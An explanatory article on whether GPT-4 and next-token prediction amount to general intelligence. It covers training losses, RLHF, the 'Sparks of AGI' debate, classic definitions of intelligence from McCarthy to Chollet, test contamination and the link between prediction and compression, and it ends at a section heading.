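# Does next-word prediction amount to general intelligence? GPT-4, definitions of intelligence and the AGI question

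## Next-word prediction, GPT-4 and the question it raised

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A language model is a neural network, a program that computes with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and it outputs probabilities for what comes next in a text. OpenAI set GPT-4's weights mostly by training it to predict the next piece of text in documents from the internet and elsewhere. GPT-4 scored near the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, wrote working programs and solved puzzles that people hadn't expected a text predictor to solve. That same month, researchers at Microsoft argued that it was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with broad abilities at about the human level. Other researchers thought the claim was silly. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what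 words mean, including the phrase "next-word prediction".

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write anything, whether an essay or computer code, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

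Training uses text that already exists, so the right answer is always to hand: it is the token that actually came next. The cost of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose the model gave probability 1/4 to one token of a document and 1/2 to the token after it. The first costs 2 bits and the second costs 1 bit. The training loss is the average cost, here 1.5 bits per token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

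$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. (In practice most software takes natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) Training consists of shifting all the weights a little, one batch of text after another, in whatever direction lowers this number.

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct token and large when it is nearly certain of a wrong one. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1/1,000, the loss is about 10 bits. In a made-up example, a sentence continues with "tea" three times out of four and with "coffee" the rest of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. Giving them 1/2 each raises the average to 1 bit, and putting 99% on "tea" raises it to 1.67 bits, because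 the loss is then so high whenever the word is "coffee". The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, and even then it stays above zero, because the sentence doesn't determine which word comes next.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes that floor as a term in its formula for predicting loss. Before the main training run was far along, the company fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $c$ is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data.

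### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose most of the details, including the size of the model and the make-up of its training data, but the report describes two stages of training. In the first, called pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in publicly available text and in text that OpenAI had licensed. The company also mixed in a small quantity of practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Pre-training produces a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next word.

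Base models continue documents and have no particular tendency to answer questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model much older and weaker than GPT-4. It continued the text as if in the middle of a history book: "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". For GPT-4's multiple-choice exams, OpenAI got around this problem by writing prompts that looked like an answer key, with several solved and explained questions followed by a new one. The most likely continuation of such a document is another explained answer, so even a base model can produce answers to the exam questions.

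The second stage was human-feedback training. OpenAI first had people write examples of good responses and trained the model to imitate them. This step usually uses the same loss as above, but on a small, carefully chosen body of text. People then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much the average rater would like a given response. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, with an algorithm called PPO that made responses with high predicted reward more likely. On some prompts, GPT-4 itself provided an additional reward by checking responses against a written rubric, for instance on whether a refusal was in the right style.

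After reinforcement learning, the network still produces a probability for every token, but those probabilities are no longer forecasts of what a document contains. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence in an answer closely tracked how often that answer was right, as one would hope of a model trained on the logarithmic loss. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, though exam scores hardly changed.

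Developers of later systems have added much more reinforcement learning. Piper credits the work after pre-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's unchanged exam scores, though Piper was writing about the systems of 2026 and counts following instructions as intelligent behaviour. Which version of a model somebody tested matters a good deal for claims about what next-word prediction alone can do.

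### The "sparks" claim

The Microsoft researchers, led by Sébastien Bubeck, worked with an early version of GPT-4 before its public release. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a May 2023 New York Times article, describes how they asked it to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 proposed arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and placing the laptop on top to support the bottle and nail. The group also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, told the New York Times that his scepticism had turned into frustration and something like fear.

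*A test of artificial intelligence* (Eisenstein, 2023) describes a drawing exercise that Bubeck found especially persuasive. The researchers asked for code that draws a unicorn, altered the code heavily, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to repair the drawing. GPT-4 put a horn back in the right place on the head. Bubeck thought this required some concept of how a unicorn is built, and called it "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

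In March 2023 the group published 155 pages of such trials under the title *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) reports that they used a definition of intelligence that psychologists had drawn up in 1994. It comes from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement with 52 signatories, and counts reasoning, planning and learning from experience among the marks of intelligence. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) reports the group's conclusion that GPT-4 could fairly be called an early, though "still incomplete", form of AGI. The researchers added that they were not claiming GPT-4 could do everything a person can, or that it had motives and goals of its own.

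"AGI" was already a loaded term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says it caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field and wanted to return to its original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a slight on everyone whose research had a more limited goal.

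Some critics attacked the paper's methods. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University described it to the New York Times as public relations in the format of a research paper, and pointed out that its own introduction called the approach subjective and informal. Mitchell told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce the experiments, since it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the group had used or how OpenAI had trained it. This objection seems right, and it also affects what the experiments show about next-word prediction. OpenAI had not yet trained Microsoft's version to avoid hate speech and misinformation, but it may already have trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's outside testers found the base model hard to use and worked mainly with an early version that had this training. If Microsoft's version was similar, the egg puzzle and the unicorn show what next-word prediction plus some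 further training can do, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

Others objected to the standard. One critic, in a blog post that Communications of the ACM republished, asked whether a calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete AGI, or Siri, or ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s that some users treated as a person. This is a fair criticism of the word "incomplete", which sets no lower limit, but it is less fair to the trials, because a calculator could have attempted only a small fraction of them. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, took a middle position in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), saying that the paper showed interesting phenomena but made claims that were far over the top.

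*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that responses to the "sparks" claim divided along much the same lines as psychologists' long dispute over *g*, the general factor. Many psychologists infer *g* because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. On that view, no list of successes could show that GPT-4 has it. By contrast, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks have since argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their position.

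### Training, ability and mechanism

Much of the debate conflates what OpenAI trained GPT-4 to do, what GPT-4 can do, and how it does it. In addition, for example, the training objective only rewards assigning a high probability to "six" after "three plus three is". The ability is getting sums right, including ones that appear nowhere in the training text. The mechanism could be a stored table of answers, a procedure that carries digits, or some mixture of the two. The table and the procedure can reach exactly the same loss on sums in the training text. Their results differ only on new sums, such as an unseen pair of long numbers, and even a perfect record on those would not reveal which procedure GPT-4 used.

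OpenAI's forecasts show the gap between GPT-4's training objective and its abilities. The company could predict GPT-4's loss and, for most groups of problems in a programming benchmark, how often the model would succeed. Other abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and the reversal could not be predicted from the steadily falling loss.

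In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes what a system is trained to do from how it works. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a mathematics problem is thinking about mathematics, not reproduction. Alexander draws a closer comparison using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, people are also trained by prediction, yet nobody concludes that predicting is all they do.

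Alexander also gives an example of a mechanism inside a network that no one would expect from the phrase "predict the next token". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. They found that the network represents its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by what amounts to rotating such curves.

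The argument shows that being trained to predict text does not rule out reasoning, but it gives no evidence that a model reasons. Selection for reproduction produced both mathematicians and barnacles, and a training objective could likewise produce networks that reason or networks that do not. Alexander's statement that the inside of an AI "probably" looks like a world model, an internal representation of how things work, therefore needs separate evidence. *Against LLM Reductionism* more cautiously argues that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes what models write, but that nobody yet knows whether prediction describes how they function or which advanced abilities such training can produce.

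Piper answers the "just a next-token predictor" dismissal differently, arguing that modern systems have had a great deal of other training. Alexander notes the obvious rejoinder that this training is a layer on top of a machine that still basically predicts tokens. The rejoinder is correct as a description of the output, since the model still emits one token at a time, but it has no bearing on what happens inside the network between one token and the next.

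Bubeck's reading of the unicorn has the reverse problem, because it infers a mechanism directly from an ability. As Mitchell warns about tests in general, a machine can take a shortcut to the right answer by using statistical associations too subtle for people to notice. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, therefore tries to trace how a model arrived at an answer instead of grading the answer alone. But a model's internal patterns can also mislead. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) examined the internal representations of several kinds of model, some as simple as random projections, which scramble data without learning anything. The researchers could predict facts about the outside world from the representations in every model, even the random projections, which are not considered intelligent. An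 orderly internal pattern is thus weak evidence for AGI unless the network also uses the pattern to do something.

The Microsoft researchers were more cautious about how GPT-4 works than their paper's title suggests. The Decoder quotes them as saying that explaining the nature and workings of systems like GPT-4 was a "formidable challenge" that had suddenly become urgent.

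## Classic definitions of intelligence and what they require

The Microsoft researchers measured GPT-4 against a definition that psychologists had written for people. AI researchers have their own definitions, and the choice among them can change whether GPT-4 qualifies as intelligent, mainly because a language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Each released version of GPT-4 had the same weights in every conversation, however many mistakes users pointed out, and only its input changed. A language model computes each token from its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. A user could therefore explain the rules of an invented card game, and GPT-4 could try to play by them until the conversation ended, but the weights retained nothing of the game. Under some definitions of intelligence, this is learning; under others, it arguably isn't, and some don't require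 learning at all.

### The 1994 statement

"Mainstream Science on Intelligence" began as a reply to reviews of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray on IQ and social class in America. The book also made claims about race, and a furious public dispute followed. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson thought that many of its critics were spreading falsehoods about intelligence research. She writes in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* that she offered the Wall Street Journal an essay on this. An editor turned it down but agreed to consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if it arrived within two weeks. Gottfredson drafted 25 points, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check them, and faxed the result to researchers she had selected, who could sign it but not revise it.

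Gottfredson invited 131 people to sign, and by the deadline 100 had replied and 52 of those had signed. The signatories included Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists who gave their names to Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. They also included Richard Lynn and J. Philippe Rushton, who were known for arguing that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. Gottfredson did not name the 48 who refused. Seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 said they didn't know enough to judge, and 30 had other reasons. In their comments, four rejected the whole concept of general intelligence, six disliked how or where the statement would appear, and four feared for their funding or position. Gottfredson is right that refusing to sign did not always mean disagreeing, but 52 signatures out of 100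 replies is weak evidence of a consensus.

The Microsoft group borrowed its definition from the first of the 25 points, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Most of the other points concern IQ tests and differences between people. Several compare racial groups, with claims that white Americans have an average IQ of about 100 and black Americans about 85, that the tests are not biased, and that the difference could have a genetic cause. Mainstream scientists now regard the genetic explanation as discredited. Critics objected to using the statement for GPT-4 because quoting its first point as a neutral consensus lends authority to the rest, including the claims about race.

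That is a good reason to cite something else, but it doesn't count against the listed abilities. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote a similar list, published by the American Psychological Association in 1996, that includes understanding complex ideas, reasoning and learning from experience. The bigger difficulty in judging a machine is the form of the definition, which Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, criticize as essentially a list of examples. It has no rule for how many of the abilities a system needs, or how much of each, so it can't be used to decide whether a system that reasons well but plans badly is intelligent. This matters less with people, because the correlations behind *g* let a tester sample a few abilities and infer the rest, but nobody can assume that this works for a machine.

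The same point excludes "book learning" and "test-taking smarts", which weakens any argument that relies on GPT-4's exam results. A model can reason or comprehend without changing its weights. Learning from experience is harder to reconcile with fixed weights, because GPT-4 lost whatever it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ended. This may not rule out intelligence, since some people with severe amnesia form almost no new lasting memories but still score normally on IQ tests, and few would call them unintelligent.

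### McCarthy: the ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational part" presumably means working out what to do, as opposed to other things that help, such as strong arms or good eyesight. People, many animals and some machines have intelligence in this sense, in varying kinds and degrees.

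McCarthy thought that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, and that researchers had given computers some of them but not others. He therefore rejected "is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question. If a program does impressively on tasks that need only the well-understood mechanisms, he thought it should count as "somewhat intelligent". His view makes the Microsoft group's phrase "still incomplete" seem less evasive than its critics thought, although he would presumably have wanted to know which mechanisms GPT-4 had and which it lacked.

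McCarthy also explained why human tests don't work well for machines. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities, but this is trivial for even a very limited computer. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". When a computer needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, McCarthy took this as a sign that its designers didn't understand how to do the task efficiently.

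McCarthy's definition covers what a system can achieve now. It doesn't require efficiency or learning, so fixed weights don't disqualify a model. He did write about a "child machine" that would improve by reading and from experience, an idea researchers had been proposing since the 1940s. He expected it to work eventually, but thought that the programs of 2007 understood language too poorly to learn much by reading. GPT-4 resembles this machine in that it acquired most of its abilities from text, but nearly all of that training took place before anyone could use it.

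### Legg and Hutter: a formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs and computer programs. They compared definitions by psychologists and summarized them in one sentence, which says that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. Their summary still implies the abilities in the 1994 statement, because an agent that couldn't plan or reason would fail in many environments. But Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a different set of abilities, including ones that people lack, could produce the same effect.

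They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns reward depends on the environment: it might be winning a game or solving a puzzle. The agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

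$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
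- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A case with only two environments shows how the sum works. In one, someone tosses two fair coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a reward of 1 if it is right. In the other, the agent plays a game of chess and earns 1 for a win. Suppose that the shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the one for chess is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-10} = 1/1024$. A chess computer always wins at chess but answers the coin question with a chess move, so its score is

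$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{1024}\cdot 1 \approx 0.001 .$$

A very simple program that can't play chess and always guesses "one head" is right half of the time. Its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{1024}\cdot 0 = 0.0625 ,$$

or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point about the chess computer Deep Blue. It would score very low, since it fails in every environment except one complicated one, and a crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off would beat it.

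Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone taking an IQ test might have to say what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, so people who answer 10 are relying on a preference for simplicity. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that share this preference.

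*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge another problem, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the toy case, if the language had the rules of chess built in, chess might take 3 bits and the coin game 10, and the chess computer would score far higher. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution. Nobody can compute an exact score for anything either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical test and conceded that building one from the formula is not straightforward.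 So the formula can't give GPT-4 a score, though it does make clear what would count as intelligence.

A language model's fixed weights would not count against it. If the coins in the toy game were biased and the game went on for many rounds, a good player would notice the surplus of heads and switch to guessing "two". The formula represents that player as a single unchanging function whose input, the history of the game, grows with each round. A language model with fixed weights fits this description closely, with the text so far as its history, but its context window limits how much history it can use. Gignac and Szodorai give a window of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, which is enough for a long conversation but far too little for a lifetime of experience.

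The score also doesn't depend on how the agent produces its actions. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it did well enough in enough environments. Emotion, consciousness and understanding matter to them only where they measurably affect performance. But they do require the agent to act, and they criticise tests in which the subject only has to continue a sequence, because succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Next-word prediction is a spectator's task during training, because the model's guess never alters the rest of the document. But the formula applies to the finished agent, whose replies do affect what the user types next.

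### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", in the 2019 wording that Gignac and Szodorai quote. Knowledge is insufficient when the system's past experience doesn't settle what it should do, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to consider everything. A program that looks up the right answer in a complete table is not intelligent by this definition, however well it performs, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs.

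Legg and Hutter, who would count the table as intelligent, consider Wang's clause about resources either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to include the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they had resources to spare. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but Wang's definition only requires that a system can cope with scarce resources.

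Gignac and Szodorai object instead that adaptation is too broad a concept. Skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and migrating birds adapt to the seasons partly by instinct. Tanning is a weak counterexample because Wang's definition covers only information-processing systems. The birds are a stronger one, since their brains do process information, and the definition needs some way to exclude instincts produced by evolution.

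A similar worry arises about language models. During training, the system adapts to a huge amount of text with limited computing power, which seems to meet Wang's requirement. Once training ends, its weights are fixed, and it can adapt only within the context window. A reader who takes "adapt" to mean lasting change would say that the training process was intelligent but the resulting model is not. Someone who accepts temporary change could still call GPT-4 intelligent during a conversation.

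### Chollet: skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on the distinction between a process and its product. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he traces two traditions in AI. One follows Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who in 1968 described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in people. The other, which Chollet associates with McCarthy, is about machines handling tasks nobody has prepared them for. Chollet thinks researchers pursued the first aim in practice while talking about the second, and that this led them to mistake skill for intelligence.

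A skill is the ability to do a particular task well, such as playing chess. When a person plays chess well, others can safely infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, because its makers have two ways to give it skill without general abilities. They can build in knowledge of the task, as the engineers of Deep Blue did, or they can supply practically unlimited training data. Chollet describes a program that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days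 of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same number of rounds, the one that ends up playing better is the more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, because learning quickly earns more reward, but it doesn't lower a system's score for knowledge its designer built in.

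Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about universality. He argues that no system is intelligent in an absolute sense, just as no athlete is fit for every environment in the universe. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but terrible at finding the longest one, and they handle puzzles in two dimensions far better than in four. He would measure general AI against the range of tasks that matter to humans. Legg and Hutter concede that a human might not score especially well on their formula. That seems a serious drawback for anyone using it to decide whether a machine has reached the human level.

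In Chollet's formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which performs the task. During training, the skill program responds to a situation and receives a score and feedback. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself and generate a new program. Evaluators then test the finished program on new situations. Chollet classifies a neural network together with its training algorithm as an intelligent system, and the trained network as a skill program. On that reading, GPT-4 as released was a skill program, and any intelligence belonged to the process that produced it.

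But the framework allows another reading. A skill program can have working memory and can adapt to new situations within its task. Chollet also makes an exception to his rule that no skill demonstrates intelligence, for a task that itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range. If a model with fixed weights can read a few examples of a really new task and then do it, the model and its context window together are behaving like an intelligent system. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this ability, using grid puzzles that give a few solved examples of each new rule.

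Even then, the comparison has to account for training data. A person who learns a new game from three examples draws on decades of experience, and GPT-4 draws on far more text than anyone could read. People also benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but Chollet argues that evolution passes on information very slowly and only about stable features of the world, so innate human knowledge is small. It consists roughly of the knowledge that objects persist and that some things act with goals, along with some elementary number and geometry. If he is right, GPT-4 learns less efficiently than people do, however skilled it is.

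How much this matters depends on whether intelligence is only efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, raises the doubt that such a broad concept can be reduced to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. He wanted a measure that would steer research away from achieving skill through extra training data or built-in knowledge, and his definition works well for that purpose. It is less convincing as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, because it would rate an elderly mathematician who learns slowly but still solves hard problems as not very intelligent.

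The table sets the five definitions side by side. The last column involves some interpretation, because none of their authors was writing about GPT-4.

| Definition | Performance or learning | Goals | Feeling | A model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1994 statement, drafted by Gottfredson | Both, as a list of abilities | Only by implication, through planning | Absent | Can have most of the abilities; what it learns in use lasts for one conversation |
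| McCarthy | Performance | Central | Absent | Can qualify |
| Legg and Hutter | Performance; learning counts through the reward it brings | Central, in the form of reward | Counts only through its effect on performance | Can qualify, within the limits of its context window |
| Wang | Learning, in the form of adaptation | Absent from the wording above | Absent | Qualifies only if temporary adaptation is enough |
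| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | Set by the task's scoring | Absent | Normally a product of intelligence; may qualify if it picks up new skills from its input |

### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai argue that most of these definitions should also require the goal to be new to whoever is pursuing it. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. They specify "maximal" because people, at least, often don't use all the ability they have. They distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has attained in a particular field through instruction or practice, and from expertise, which is an exceptionally high level of performance after extensive practice. The bar exam is one of their examples of an achievement test, so by their definitions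 GPT-4's bar exam result, its most famous in 2023, demonstrated achievement rather than intelligence.

There is strong evidence that people can get better at a test without improving the broader ability it is meant to measure. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for about 250 hours raised this to 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. Yet in another study, training people to remember digits did not even improve their memory for letters. Practice also raises scores on Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. People who took a 36-question version three times got about two more questions right at each repeat, but researchers have attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategy, not to better reasoning.

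Gignac and Szodorai therefore want intelligence tests to use tasks the test taker has never seen. Ideally, the test taker wouldn't know what type of question to expect either. But AI developers often train systems on the same kinds of items they use for testing. Test questions can also leak into a language model's training data by accident, which is hard to prevent entirely. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in early 2024 that there was better evidence for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence.

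Novelty has to be a matter of degree. Taken literally, the requirement looks impossible for a model trained on much of the internet, which contains questions of nearly every type that people have thought of, including IQ tests. It would also disqualify much human testing. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate proper scoring in an intelligence test with a vocabulary question on the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having come across the word. Adults who take a reasoning test have also seen puzzles before. A reasonable version would require that the particular problem be new and that no memorised procedure solve it, but would allow its elements to be familiar.

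An invalid test doesn't show that someone lacks the ability being tested. Someone who memorises the answers to Raven's matrices ruins the test without becoming any less intelligent. Similarly, GPT-4's exposure to bar exam questions weakens the exam as evidence, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would fail on something unfamiliar. So the distinction doesn't rule out intelligence in a model trained on the internet, but it does shift the burden of proof, because a model with so much training data could succeed at many tasks by having practised them.

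Evidence can still meet that burden if examiners write problems after the training data ends, or choose ones that nobody has yet solved, so that no training document contains the answer. The Microsoft group's egg-stacking puzzle was also meant to be new, but it is weaker evidence because outsiders could not check the undisclosed training data for a similar one.

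## Theory: what a system must learn to predict text well

Some researchers think the training objective is itself a reason to expect intelligence, whatever the tests show, because a system has to understand what a text is about to predict it very well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when GPT-4 came out, illustrated this in 2023 with a detective novel that has a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. Someone who has followed the clues can predict that name, but someone who knows only which words tend to follow which can do little better than pick a suspect at random.

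Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. People write what they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work those out too. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early OpenAI result consistent with this. In 2017, the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network also became a first-rate detector of whether a review was happy or angry, which Radford had not intended, because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the next character.

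The detective novel is a harder case, because solving the crime barely lowers the loss. With five equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit lowers the loss on the name from 2.3 bits to almost zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is a reduction of about 0.00002 bits per token. A model could also get part of that reduction without solving the crime, by favouring the least suspicious character, as experienced readers do. Sutskever's argument works better for abilities that help a little on many tokens, such as keeping track of where the characters are and what each of them knows.

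Patel raised the common objection that a system trained to predict people can at best match them. Sutskever answered that one could ask a strong enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. He said that perhaps no such person exists, but the network might extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He offered no evidence for this. He also said that the approach used at the time would go very far but probably wasn't the exact form AGI would take.

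Cao and Vempala (2025) give an example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that better supports his conclusion, though they use it to make a different point. A writer can multiply the primes 83 and 97, then write "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97". A predictor sees 8051 first and has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists read a result off an instrument and write it down, but a predictor would have to foresee it. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities that the people who wrote the text lack, but this doesn't show that training gets close to perfect prediction.

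### From a probability to a code length

Sutskever also talked about compressing the statistics of text, and the link between prediction and compression is exact. Lossless compression, as in a zip program, rewrites a file in fewer bits from which software can recover the original perfectly. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code length for a message is minus the logarithm of its probability. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this length is the training loss multiplied by the number of tokens.

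A method called arithmetic coding turns the probabilities into a string of bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurs. In the earlier example of a two-token document with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, the first token's part might run from 0.5 to 0.75. The method divides that part in the same way, and the second token gets half of it, say from 0.5 to 0.625. In binary, the numbers in this range are exactly the ones that begin 0.100, so the three digits 100 identify the document. The losses on the two tokens, 2 bits and 1 bit, also add up to three bits. To recover the text, software runs the same model, computes the same intervals and checks at each step which token's part contains the encoded number.

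*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that the code for a whole message, however long, is at most about two bits longer than the ideal. Lowering a model's loss and shortening the compressed file are therefore the same task. Conversely, a compressor such as gzip can be turned into a predictor by giving a high probability to whichever symbol adds the fewest bits to the compressed file.

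Predicting text well might require understanding. For example, a file might list pairs of four-digit numbers with their products. A predictor that gives all ten digits equal probability needs about 27 bits to encode an eight-digit product, while one that can multiply needs almost none. Ordinary patterns, such as even factors giving even products, save only a few bits. The rest of the saving comes from using the rule that generated the data. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), Sutskever has used compression in this way to explain why systems can learn so much from unlabelled data.

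### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

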